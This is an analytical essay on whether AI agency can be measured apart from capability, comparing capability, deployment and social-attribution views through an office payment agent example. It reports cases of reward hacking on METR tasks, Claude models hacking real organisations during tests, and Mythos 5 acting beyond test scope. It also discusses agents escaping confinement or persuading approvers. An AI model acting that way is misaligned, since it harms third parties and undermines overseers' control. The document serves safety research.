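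A 50% horizon is an average, and success rates vary a good deal among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons since 2023 have doubled about every 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days), which is roughly a sevenfold increase each year. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which it first measured in February 2026, is about 12 hours, down from roughly 14.5 hours before METR corrected an error.

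Models have since exceeded the range that the test can measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month later, METR (2026) ran the newer Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate several-week frontier research projects, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

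METR stresses that "time horizon" measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system can act alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

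Tasks like these require long-term planning, and they also involve underspecification because METR does not prescribe the steps. This supports the capability view, since a single number, obtained like any other test score, captures a large part of two of the four characteristics. The number has less to do with the other two. Because METR supplies the tools and the goal, evaluators cannot learn from it how directly a customer will let the model act on the world, or what goals the model tends to pursue when the instructions leave room for choice.

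Unlike most work, METR's tasks are also self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. An accounts clerk, for example, has to know which supplier will tolerate a late payment. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, so a horizon of 12 hours does not mean that a model could replace somebody for a day and a half.

### Sorting agents by what they can do

Company frameworks and time horizons mostly concern a model's abilities, but organisations that use AI may have dozens of agents to approve and cannot study each in depth. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes that these organisations sort agents by capability. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. The paper's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework starts with 13 capabilities in three groups: cognitive (such as planning and choosing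 tools), interaction (such as searching the internet and making payments) and operational (such as running code and managing files).

The framework links each capability to the ways it can go wrong and to measures that would help. An agent can fail by itself, a malicious outsider can manipulate it, or one of its tools can malfunction. For instance, an agent that searches the internet might read a web page that contains an attacker's hidden instructions. The framework recommends measures such as filtering web content before the model reads it.

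Khoo and colleagues give several reasons for sorting this way. There are too many tools to regulate one by one, and several search tools may allow the same action while one connection to a code-hosting site allows many. They consider agents with more capabilities inherently riskier, so an organisation can examine these more closely and approve simpler ones quickly. People without technical training also find it easier to think about actions than about software components.

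They illustrate the method with two hypothetical agents. Researcher, which searches the web and writes reports, has three of the capabilities. Based on these and the agent's components and design, they find 38 risks that could apply. The company then rates each risk from one to five for likelihood and impact and keeps those above its thresholds, which leaves 10 risks and 17 recommended measures. Vibe Coder, which builds simple web apps for people who cannot program, has seven capabilities and 48 possible risks, 25 of them above the thresholds.

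The difference between 10 and 25 is partly due to the company using Vibe Coder being more cautious, since it keeps risks with a likelihood of three whereas the other requires four. Comparing 38 with 48 is fairer, and suggests that most risks on the list come with any agent. The examples only show how the method works, and Khoo and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether the risks and remedies they list are the right ones.

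More importantly, the framework defines capabilities more broadly than what a model can do at its best. They are the actions that a system can autonomously execute with the tools and resources it has access to. One of them, official communication, means publishing statements on an organisation's behalf without human oversight. So the office agent can carry out business transactions and the chat assistant cannot, even though they use the same model. The framework distinguishes the two jobs correctly, but only because its definition of "capability" includes much of what other researchers call affordances.

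Khoo and colleagues' approach also applies only to agentic systems, so an organisation has to decide which of its systems are agents before using it. They have shown that capabilities are a convenient way to sort agents, but not that the distinction between agents and other software is unnecessary.

### Agency as a by-product of capability

Chan and colleagues, who oppose the capability view, give it some support by conceding that agency may emerge from general improvements in capability even if designers do not deliberately add it. For example, developers train language models to predict text from the internet, but the models also learn to reason through a sequence of steps, which is useful for long tasks. They do this much better when someone adds "let's think step by step" to the question. Researchers also scaled up a reinforcement learning system until it could adapt to unfamiliar problems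 in a simulated three-dimensional world about as well as people, without being told how to solve them.

Chan and colleagues go further in answering the objection that more agentic systems may be a long way off. Training larger models with more data and computing power improves performance in fairly predictable ways. They expect this scaling, without any major breakthrough, to produce systems that act in wider environments, over longer periods and with less human help. If they are right, a forecaster who knows how capable the next model will be can also estimate roughly how agentic it will be.

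But something can result from improved capability without being the same thing as capability. The concession also applies mainly to underspecification and long-term planning, which depend heavily on skill. Directness of impact cannot emerge from training in the same way, because people usually have to connect the model to an email account or a bank before it can act on the world. Goal-directedness is somewhere in between, because training may make a model better at pursuing goals, but which goals it pursues, and how persistently, also depends on what its developers reward.

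### Limited capability as a reason for low risk

Experts assessing current models also give capability a leading role. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

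The review was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Still, it is significant that reviewers who doubted a company's alignment evidence and safeguards could be reassured mainly by the limits of its models' capabilities.

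This is good evidence that capability limits catastrophic harm, because agency can't make a model cause a catastrophe it is too weak to cause. It is much weaker evidence that agency adds nothing. The prediction test compares systems of equal capability, and that comparison matters most when both systems can do the damage. The limit also doesn't rule out smaller harms, such as an office agent sending money to the wrong supplier, which takes very little skill.

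The ceiling on capabilities may not last long either. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again supported Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. As capabilities grow, arguments that risk is low will have to rest on what models are inclined to do and what people allow them to do, rather than on what models can't do.

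### Able, inclined and allowed

The main weakness of the capability view is that a system's ability to act alone does not show whether it is inclined to, or whether anyone has given it the chance. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI listed five claims that could support a conclusion that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. Measuring autonomous capability would test only one of them, that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. Two others concern the model's inclinations. They are that it applies human values in new situations and that it follows instructions even when they are vague. The other two concern its surroundings. They are that people and monitoring systems would catch harmful actions and that restricted permissions would make such actions impossible.

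Time horizons have the same limitation, as METR's procedure shows. Reviewers look for runs in which a model succeeded by reward hacking and correct the scores, because cheating is poor evidence of skill. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes to be illegitimate. Removing these makes the capability score more accurate, but the score then leaves out the cheating, which a company would want to know about before letting the model use its payment account unsupervised.

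Recent accidents during testing show how much a model's ability to do harm depends on its access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. On a sealed network, the same models with the same instructions could not have reached those organisations.

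A model's inclinations matter too. In a test of Claude Mythos 5, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs. All 43 runs used the same model, so the testers might have learned from a capability score that Mythos 5 could do such things, but not that it would do them in about a fifth of the runs.

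A defender of the capability view can reply that evaluators should also test for inclinations, as Shevlane and colleagues recommend, and record access separately, as the EU's Code of Practice does. Doing both may well make a separate agency score unnecessary, but a defender who makes this reply gives up the claim that agency is one more capability.

The other possible reply is to assume the worst, as in Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb, and control every model according to the most harm it could do. This is a sensible precaution for a model that could help start an epidemic, but in the accounts office it would mean the same controls for the chat assistant as for the office agent. To concentrate on the riskier of the two, the company has to look at how it has set them up.

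## The case that agency is a deployment setting

When the company connected its model to the office email and the payment account, it changed what the model could reach but not the model itself. On the deployment view, most of what people call agency comes from choices like this one. Feng and colleagues defend this view in the most detail, though only for autonomy. They argue that developers can decide how much an agent does without its user's involvement, even when its capabilities and environment stay fixed.

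*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise calls autonomy "an engineering and deployment property". Morris and colleagues instead suggested in 2023 that systems reach higher levels of autonomy as they come closer to artificial general intelligence, a view Lassiter and Bent contrast with that of Feng and colleagues.

### One request, five roles

Feng and colleagues make their case with an imaginary agent that can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate a computer it shares with its user. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the United States economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The user plays five different roles in turn, while the model, the tools and the request stay the same.

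A user acting as an operator does the planning. The user decides to read reports first and look for data later, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. The agent may be able to plan the whole project, but it leaves that to the user.

A user who acts as a collaborator shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, assigns the reading to the agent and keeps the data analysis. When the agent meets a paywall, it tells the user, who decides that the agent can skip the article. The user can take over any of the agent's tasks at any time.

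The agent leads when the user is a consultant. It asks the user which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can comment, request changes or pause the work, but may be unable to edit the results directly or take control.

A user acting as an approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. The agent asks for a password if a database needs one, and otherwise skips articles it can't open. It chooses the datasets and the report's format, but asks the user to confirm the format.

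An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. The agent works around obstacles on its own and delivers a finished report with charts.

Feng and colleagues add that an agent's autonomy need not match its capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task.

These are sketches, but records of real use support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among the longest sessions, the time it worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, whereas it should have jumped with each model release if better models were the whole cause. This suggested to Anthropic that existing models could handle more autonomy than they were exercising.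 Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often when something seemed unusual. The longest sessions may not be typical, and people may also have started giving the agent longer tasks.

The argument counts against relying on capability tests that leave out the user. Some companies' safety frameworks treat a model as riskier once it can finish certain tasks alone, such as earning money. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that earns money unaided and another that fails only because it has to wait for approval. A test without a user would rate the second agent safer, but the two are about equally risky if a user can approve the step with one click. The approval step also provides no protection if the user always clicks yes.

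### Two levers

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency because they see them as two ways to control an agent. They contrast their unsupervised calculator agent with one that has more agency but less autonomy, because it has many tools and keeps asking its user for feedback. A company worried about its office agent could likewise limit what the agent can do by disconnecting the payment account, or limit what it can do alone by making a clerk approve each payment.

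Feng and colleagues therefore use "agency" to mean something close to affordances, which has little to do with goals or planning. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, also warns against confusing agency with autonomy. But it uses "agency" differently, to cover goal-directedness, deception, persuasion and other aspects of behaviour.

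Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat autonomy and agency as separate settings but argue against choosing them independently. They grade agency by what an agent can do, from reasoning about supplied text to taking actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. More autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct an agent's mistakes, so Safin and Balta recommend giving a more autonomous agent less agency unless it is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

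One example is a public-sector system that sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. Its designers could have required an expert to approve every email, but they left that step out as the sorting became more accurate. The system now refers a document to an expert only when its confidence is low. Autonomy was still a choice, but the designers made it because capability had improved. If most organisations behave like this, autonomy and capability will rise together in the records even though they are different things, which makes it harder to tell which predicts harm.

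### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) draws a broader distinction between capability and power, where power means the ability to modify one's environment. They point out that modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better knowledge and tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to the fear that rising capability will give AI systems more power, and that this power will lead to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they would concentrate on stopping capable systems from becoming so powerful. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can do this with very capable systems, so they concentrate on making powerful systems safe.

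Most of their methods come from older fields. Under the security principle of "least privilege", a system has access only to what its task requires. A circuit breaker stops operations automatically when a measure crosses a safety threshold. The Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices, led to new circuit breakers in stock trading. Designers can also make actions reversible. In the accounts office, this could mean a payment tool that accepts only known suppliers, stops after an unusual number of payments and holds each payment for a day.

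They put less faith in having a person approve every action. They argue that in most settings this removes much of the benefit of automation, so either the person ends up approving actions without checking them or the firm loses business to a less careful competitor. AI as Normal Technology, their website, argues more generally that many limits on a system's power are and should be external to it, so that it cannot overcome them by improving its own design.

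Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to grant power gradually. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. This is a prediction about how careful organisations will be, and it is more convincing for a robot that people see stealing than for an agent whose mistakes take months to appear in the accounts.

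### The driving levels

Engineers have long divided work between people and machines in this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles of Feng and colleagues and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely.

The best-known scale is for cars. The engineering standards body SAE International issued it in 2014 and revised it in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale has six levels, from no automation at level 0 to full automation at level 5. SAE's *Automated Driving* (2014) calls the step from level 2 to level 3 a key distinction, because from level 3 upward the system performs the entire driving task while it is switched on. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains that at level 2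 the car may steer and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. At level 3, the driver has to respond when the system signals that it needs help.

The level belongs to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels during a journey. This supports the deployment view, since the car's hardware and software stay the same. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) applies a similar rule to programming teams, where one agent may have different levels of autonomy for different tasks.

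But a driver can choose only among the features that engineers have built, so nobody can switch an ordinary car to level 4. Capability limits how much autonomy makes sense, and people choose a level below that limit. *Separating Capability from Permission* assumes the same relationship.

SAE defines each role by what the design expects of people, whatever they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver. This definition is useful for deciding what a car's design requires, but less useful for predicting crashes. AI agents raise the same problem. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and the company suggests that manual review can become a habit. Most of those requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate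 is unsurprising. Still, a clerk who approves every payment without reading it is effectively an observer, despite having the role of approver. To predict harm, the clerk's employer would need to know how closely the clerk checks the payments.

### How well the view fits the four characteristics

Directness of impact fits the deployment view best. Whoever deploys a system decides which tools it has and whether a person must approve their use. The EU's Code of Practice lists both under affordances. Safin and Balta note that the same model may have read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another. However, autonomy alone gives a system little direct impact. In the economics example, even the version with an observer mostly produces a report, which somebody must read and act on before it affects anyone else.

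Underspecification is partly a deployment setting. The user's request is equally vague in all five roles, and the role determines how much of the remaining planning the agent does. But changing the role does not make a system better at reaching a goal without detailed instructions. A user who becomes an observer will still get a bad report if the model is bad at research.

The same is true of long-term planning. If a company wiped the office agent's memory every night, the agent couldn't plan a month of payments around the cash available. Safin and Balta similarly argue that agents without lasting memory can't keep track of a long task. So a deployer can stop a model from planning far ahead, but can't do much to improve one that plans badly.

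Goal-directedness fits this case worst. A deployer can write the goal, and careful wording helps. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, systems that complete a task in an unwanted way often do so because people specified it badly. But how a system pursues its goal and responds to obstacles comes largely from training. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe reinforcement learning that optimises a single objective over a long period as notorious for producing misaligned systems, though they think such agents would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The model's developer chooses the training method, and a customer cannot reverse that choice by changing deployment settings.

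Narayanan's later keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), makes the same difficulty clearer. It criticises the industry for treating an agent as suitable for automation just because it can run with no user present. An agent that works alone should behave consistently, while one that helps a novelist should explore different possibilities, so developers should train the two differently. Narayanan's team found that over about two years, models' accuracy rose dramatically while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. A company that moves its clerk from approver to observer immediately gives the agent more autonomy without making it more reliable.

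### Settings that rely on the model

Some settings also work only if the agent cooperates. A user acting as consultant or approver depends partly on the agent to recognise when it should ask. Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) reports that Claude Code often limits its own autonomy by asking for clarification. This behaviour is welcome, but it means the model's propensities help determine how much autonomy it has in practice.

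Safin and Balta separate controls that depend on the agent's judgement from controls that do not. In what they call escalation, the agent decides when to stop and ask, whereas a checkpoint always stops the work at the same step. They also describe "tool fencing", in which the tool rejects forbidden requests whatever the model does. If the office agent must ask about suspicious invoices, its safety depends on what it finds suspicious. Its judgement matters much less if the payment tool rejects payments to any account that is not on an approved list.

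### When a system gets outside its settings

The main objection to the deployment view is that a setting limits a system only while the system stays within it. An agent might find a flaw in the software that confines it, as in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It might also influence the people who approve its actions. Feng and colleagues ask whether a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky ones.

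Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that these are failures of security. They class an agent that escapes and copies itself as a misalignment risk, but argue that the main defences are those that protect against human attackers, such as better cybersecurity and sturdier infrastructure. They also expect AI to help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, and predict that it will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

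The reply about persuasion overlooks users who approve nearly every request. They need no persuading, and may not realise that any interest is at stake. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the broader claim that control without alignment is enough to keep the risk down.

The reply about security works better for some recent accidents than for others. A correct configuration would have stopped the Claude models that broke into real organisations during hacking tests. But in the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, the internet access was deliberate. The testers could have set a tighter technical limit, but for many useful jobs, any limit that allows the work also leaves room for harm. For example, an agent that is allowed to pay new suppliers could pay a fraudster posing as one.

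Even where security does fail, the setting does not determine how likely the failure is. Let $S$ be the deployment setting, $B$ a breach of it and $H$ harm, as before. Then

$$P(H \mid S) = P(H \mid S, \text{no } B)\,P(\text{no } B \mid S) + P(H \mid S, B)\,P(B \mid S)$$

The first term covers harm while the system stays within its limits, such as the office agent paying the wrong supplier. The second covers harm after it gets out. $P(B \mid S)$ is practically zero for a calculator program, but with the same barrier it could be much higher for a model that is good at hacking and inclined to try. A company deciding how much security to buy therefore has to know what its model can do and tends to do, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the remedy is better security.

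## The case that agency is not a quantity a system has

Those who treat agency as a source of harm, a capability or a deployment setting all assume that one system can have more of it than another. Timaite and Castelle reject this assumption. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology (the study of language in social life), they argue that agency is a status that people attribute to each other, and sometimes to machines, in particular situations. They therefore call it nonsensical to say that a system's agency is increasing.

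Timaite and Castelle's targets include Chan and colleagues, who they say avoid defining agency directly and describe its increase through a mix of properties, some of which nobody can observe.

If the office agent pays a fraudulent invoice, a lawyer might blame the company, the finance director the agent, and an engineer whoever wrote its instructions. If Timaite and Castelle are right, these people are working out who or what counts as an agent in this case, and examining the model could not settle the question.

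### How people grant agency

Laura Ahearn, a linguistic anthropologist, wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". Ahearn wanted researchers to study how different societies treat agency instead. Some languages make this easier to observe. In languages with ergative marking, speakers mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". In Samoan, such markers can give clues about whom a speaker regards as an agent. English speakers can easily leave the agent out, as in "the window broke".

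Grammar is good evidence of how people assign agency, but it cannot show that there is nothing else to measure. People also disagree about whether a room is warm, yet a thermometer can still measure its temperature. Timaite and Castelle would reply that no instrument can measure agency in this way, because part of being an agent is that others hold you to account.

Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2016. They described autonomy as an effect of how people talk and of practical arrangements that join people to machines or separate them, rather than an intrinsic capacity of a machine. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology's *Artificial intelligence* gives an example from Suchman. A robot that walks around seems to make its own decisions, but when it is in storage or under repair, the labour and equipment it depends on become obvious. The office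 agent likewise looks less independent once someone counts the bookkeeper who maintains its list of suppliers and the technician who renews its access to the bank.

Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, call agency "a socially granted license" to act, which an entity acquires in social practices and which others monitor. They distinguish types of agent by the abilities people attribute to them and by their relative power in social networks. Such a licence can be informal, as when colleagues gradually stop checking a new employee's every email.

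But attributions can come in degrees. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which psychologists asked people about the mental faculties of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. They found that people perceive minds along two dimensions, one of which was agency, the capacity to plan and act. Timaite and Castelle say that people increasingly ascribe agency to language models. So even on their view, "increasing agency" can coherently describe a change in people's attitudes.

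### What AI researchers meant by the word

Timaite and Castelle searched Google Scholar for terms such as "AI agent" and "language agent" and examined the most cited works. They then traced each definition back to its sources and forward to later publications that cited it. They chose six of these definitions, dating from 1993 to 1997, as typical examples.

They compared the six definitions with a broader concept of agency from the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman. That concept has two parts, flexibility and accountability, each with three elements. Only two of these elements appear in all six definitions.

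| Part | Element | Meaning | Definitions that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Control | Determining whether a behaviour occurs | 6 |
| Flexibility | Composition | Designing behaviour to accomplish something | 6 |
| Flexibility | Anticipation | Foreseeing how others will react | 1 |
| Accountability | Evaluation | Receiving praise or blame and giving reasons on demand | 0 |
| Accountability | Entitlement | Having a right to act | 0 |
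| Accountability | Obligation | Having a duty to act | 1 |

Cristiano Castelfranchi is the exception in both cases. He studied systems of several interacting agents and considered autonomy an "intrinsically social notion". For example, an agent that benefits from another's help may be obliged to return the favour.

The researchers also disagreed about autonomy. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a classic AI textbook, considered a system autonomous if it used its own experience to reach a goal, and it did not much matter to them who had chosen the goal. The roboticist Tim Smithers considered a system autonomous only if its behaviour originated in the system itself and an observer could not predict it.

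Timaite and Castelle conclude that this concept of agency is incoherent if accountability is fundamental to agency. They have good evidence that the best-known definitions left accountability out, but the omission alone doesn't make those definitions incoherent, because researchers can choose to define a term more narrowly for technical use. Physicists define "work" without mentioning wages, and their definition is coherent. Chan and colleagues say they use "agency" in a narrow sense, for algorithmic systems only.

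The broader concept also includes more of the narrow one than Timaite and Castelle acknowledge. Control, composition and anticipation all concern what an entity, or a group of people and machines together, can do. Those abilities could vary in degree even if accountability could not.

Timaite and Castelle make a more specific criticism of recent experiments on deception. In some, researchers prompt a model with an objective that involves deceiving someone and then observe whether it does. Timaite and Castelle argue that these researchers have already treated the model as an agent, with a duty to follow instructions and an ability to foresee how others will react, so it is unsurprising that they find deception. This is a fair warning about reading intentions into a model's answers, but it has less force when a model acts outside its instructions. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude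 Mythos 5, for instance, the model's actions affected real people and organisations, whatever anyone believed about its intentions.

### Who gets the blame

Timaite and Castelle also make the political objection that if the public comes to see AI models as agents, companies can shift blame for accidents onto their products. They are especially wary of proposals to make AI agents legal persons, because a company could then avoid liability for what its agent does. They call this "agency washing". They think such legal status is unlikely in the near future.

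Petersen and Almor write in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* that some companies have already denied legal responsibility for information their AI systems produced. They cite a dispute that Air Canada lost over false information from its chatbot.

Chan and colleagues anticipated the objection. They separate agency from responsibility. They compare a company that deploys an agentic system to an employer, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. The employee's ability to make decisions does not excuse the employer. They also want people to look beyond individual developers to economic incentives and company culture.

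Chan and colleagues discuss critics who call AI agency a myth that hides the people behind the technology, including poorly paid workers. They share these concerns but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who think an AI system cannot have agency will not recognise when they are giving up their own. A company that describes its office agent as "just software" could easily overlook that its staff no longer decide which suppliers to pay.

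The distinction between agency and responsibility is sound in principle, but people may not apply it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave each of about 160 people one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI were to blame.

| Story | Average blame on the user | Average blame on the AI |
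|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Blame shifted from the user to the AI when the AI chose the means, and letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. But the user who specified the means had ordered a crime and the user who left them to the AI had not, so the users' conduct probably explains part of the shift.

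In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the first two stories. Participants' ratings of the developer's blame did not differ significantly between the two stories. Mentioning the developer made people judge the user less harshly but hardly changed their view of the AI. This suggests that more agentic systems shift blame away from users more than from the companies Timaite and Castelle worry about. But the developer behaved badly in both stories, ignoring security test results in one and skipping the tests in the other. A company trying to avoid blame would describe its conduct more favourably.

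Petersen and Almor tested the effect of wording more directly. They told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure. The other version presented the chatbot as the company's tool. In a statistical model that accounted for the students' experience with AI, the first version reduced how responsible they held the company. But the company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher in the first version (72 out of 100) than in the second (69). Petersen and Almor consider the averages uninformative because many answers clustered at 50 and 100. Still, an effect that appears only in the model is weak evidence that describing AI as an agent protects companies. In both versions, the students on average held the company more responsible than the chatbot.

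There is better evidence that blame depends on more than what an entity does. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a human to make money and the human chose to hack banks, the human's average blame rating was 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. In another version, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for the user who had told the AI to make money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different.

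### Profiles instead of scores

Timaite and Castelle give good reason to distrust a single agency score, but one can reject such a score and still hold that agency comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also find agency hard to place on one scale. They suggest giving each system a profile of seven capacities: representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning and acting independently.

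Chai and Railton apply this to very simple agents too. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims toward light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a coral reef. A grain of sand in the current might follow the same path. Chai and Railton hold that the larva is fundamentally different from the grain because it uses information and its own resources to complete a task. This difference would exist even if nobody had ever seen a larva or held one accountable, so it is hard to believe that agency in every useful sense is a matter of attribution.

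A small calculation shows what goes wrong when someone turns a profile into a score. Suppose an evaluator gives the office agent 9 for directness of impact and 3 for long-term planning, and gives a research agent 2 and 8. With weights $w_D$ and $w_P$, the score is

$$A = w_D D + w_P P$$

If both weights are 1, the office agent scores 12 and the research agent scores 10. Doubling the weight on planning reverses the order, with scores of 15 and 18. Measuring the two systems more carefully would not settle which weights are right. An insurer could choose the weights that best predict mistaken payments, but the result would be a risk score for that harm, and another harm might need different weights.

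Chan and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they do not weight their four characteristics. They can rank two systems when one is at least as high as the other on every characteristic, as the office agent is relative to the chat assistant. They cannot rank the office agent against the research agent, but their argument does not depend on that ranking.

### Recording who approves what

The objection to scores is even weaker when applied to plain facts, such as whether a person approves each payment. An inspector can check this in the payment records. The lawyer, the finance director and the engineer could agree on it while still disagreeing about whether the software is an agent.

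Approval is a relation between a system and the people around it, and relations can have quantities. A debt exists only between a borrower and a lender, but it has an exact size. If the agent makes 50 payments and a clerk approves 10, then 40 went out without approval. Timaite and Castelle come close to accepting this. They grant that levels of autonomy are arguably relational when those levels describe how much control a person exercises over a system, but they reject the idea that a system could have "full autonomy" as a property of its own.

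Their argument does show how such records can mislead. A payment may be recorded as "no human involved" because nobody took part at the moment it was made, even though a bookkeeper had corrected the supplier's details that morning. If the company dismissed the bookkeeper because the agent seemed to work alone, the agent might make more errors even though its software and permissions had not changed. A useful record would therefore include the people whose work the system depends on, as well as those who approve its actions.

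Directness of impact withstands the objection best, because inspectors can check it against events. Goal-directedness is more vulnerable to it, because Chan and colleagues define it by whether a system "acts as if" it had an objective, and two observers may interpret the same behaviour differently. The social origins of the word "agency" do not settle whether an experiment can reduce that disagreement, which is a question about measurement.

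### Sorting by licence

Timaite and Castelle want regulators to develop licences that establish who is accountable for AI agents. Their example is self-driving cars in California, where insurance is required and the state has both granted and revoked permission to operate. This suggests a list of risk categories, though they do not draw one up themselves. Regulators could sort systems by what they have permission to do, who granted that permission, who can withdraw it and who answers for the results.

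A licence for the office agent might cover payments to known suppliers up to a fixed amount, with the finance director answerable for mistakes. A payment to an unknown supplier would fall outside the licence. A payment within it would belong in a different category if the director had left and nobody had taken over. Two companies could run the same software with the same permissions and still present different risks, because only one has somebody who must investigate complaints and compensate victims. That difference would not appear in a list of capabilities or tools.

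However, a regulator needs evidence of how well a car drives before deciding whether to license it, and the same is true of an accounts agent. The licence records a decision about acceptable risk, and that decision requires knowing what the system can do, what it tends to do and what it can access.

AI systems can also cause harm before society recognises them as agents. Timaite and Castelle doubted in 2025 that people could hold AI agents to account as they do each other. Blaming a model seems pointless if it does not learn from the experience, and the reasons it gives afterwards may have little to do with what produced its answer. They also asked whether anyone would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return. Because such questions sounded absurd, they predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent". Castelle's *Is Language Social Action?* (2026) still describes continual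 learning as an unsolved problem, but reports that businesses already use agentic language models every day. Companies have given these systems real work without first settling whether they are agents in the social sense, and a wrong payment costs a company the same amount whether or not they are.

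## Can agency be measured apart from capability?

Researchers can measure agency apart from capability only if some of what makes a system agentic is not a capability. The table below sorts the four characteristics using the three lists in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*. The Code does not use the four characteristics, so matching them to its entries takes some judgement.

| Characteristic | Mainly | Closest entries in the Code | What falls under another heading |
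|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Capability | Operating autonomously; learning new tasks | How many gaps people leave for the system to fill (affordance) |
| Long-term planning | Capability | Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | Whether the system has a lasting memory (affordance) |
| Goal-directedness | Propensity | "Goal-pursuing"; harmful resistance to changes in its goals; "power-seeking" | Skill at reaching the goal (capability) |
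| Directness of impact | Affordance | Access to tools; level of human oversight | Skill at using the tools (capability) |

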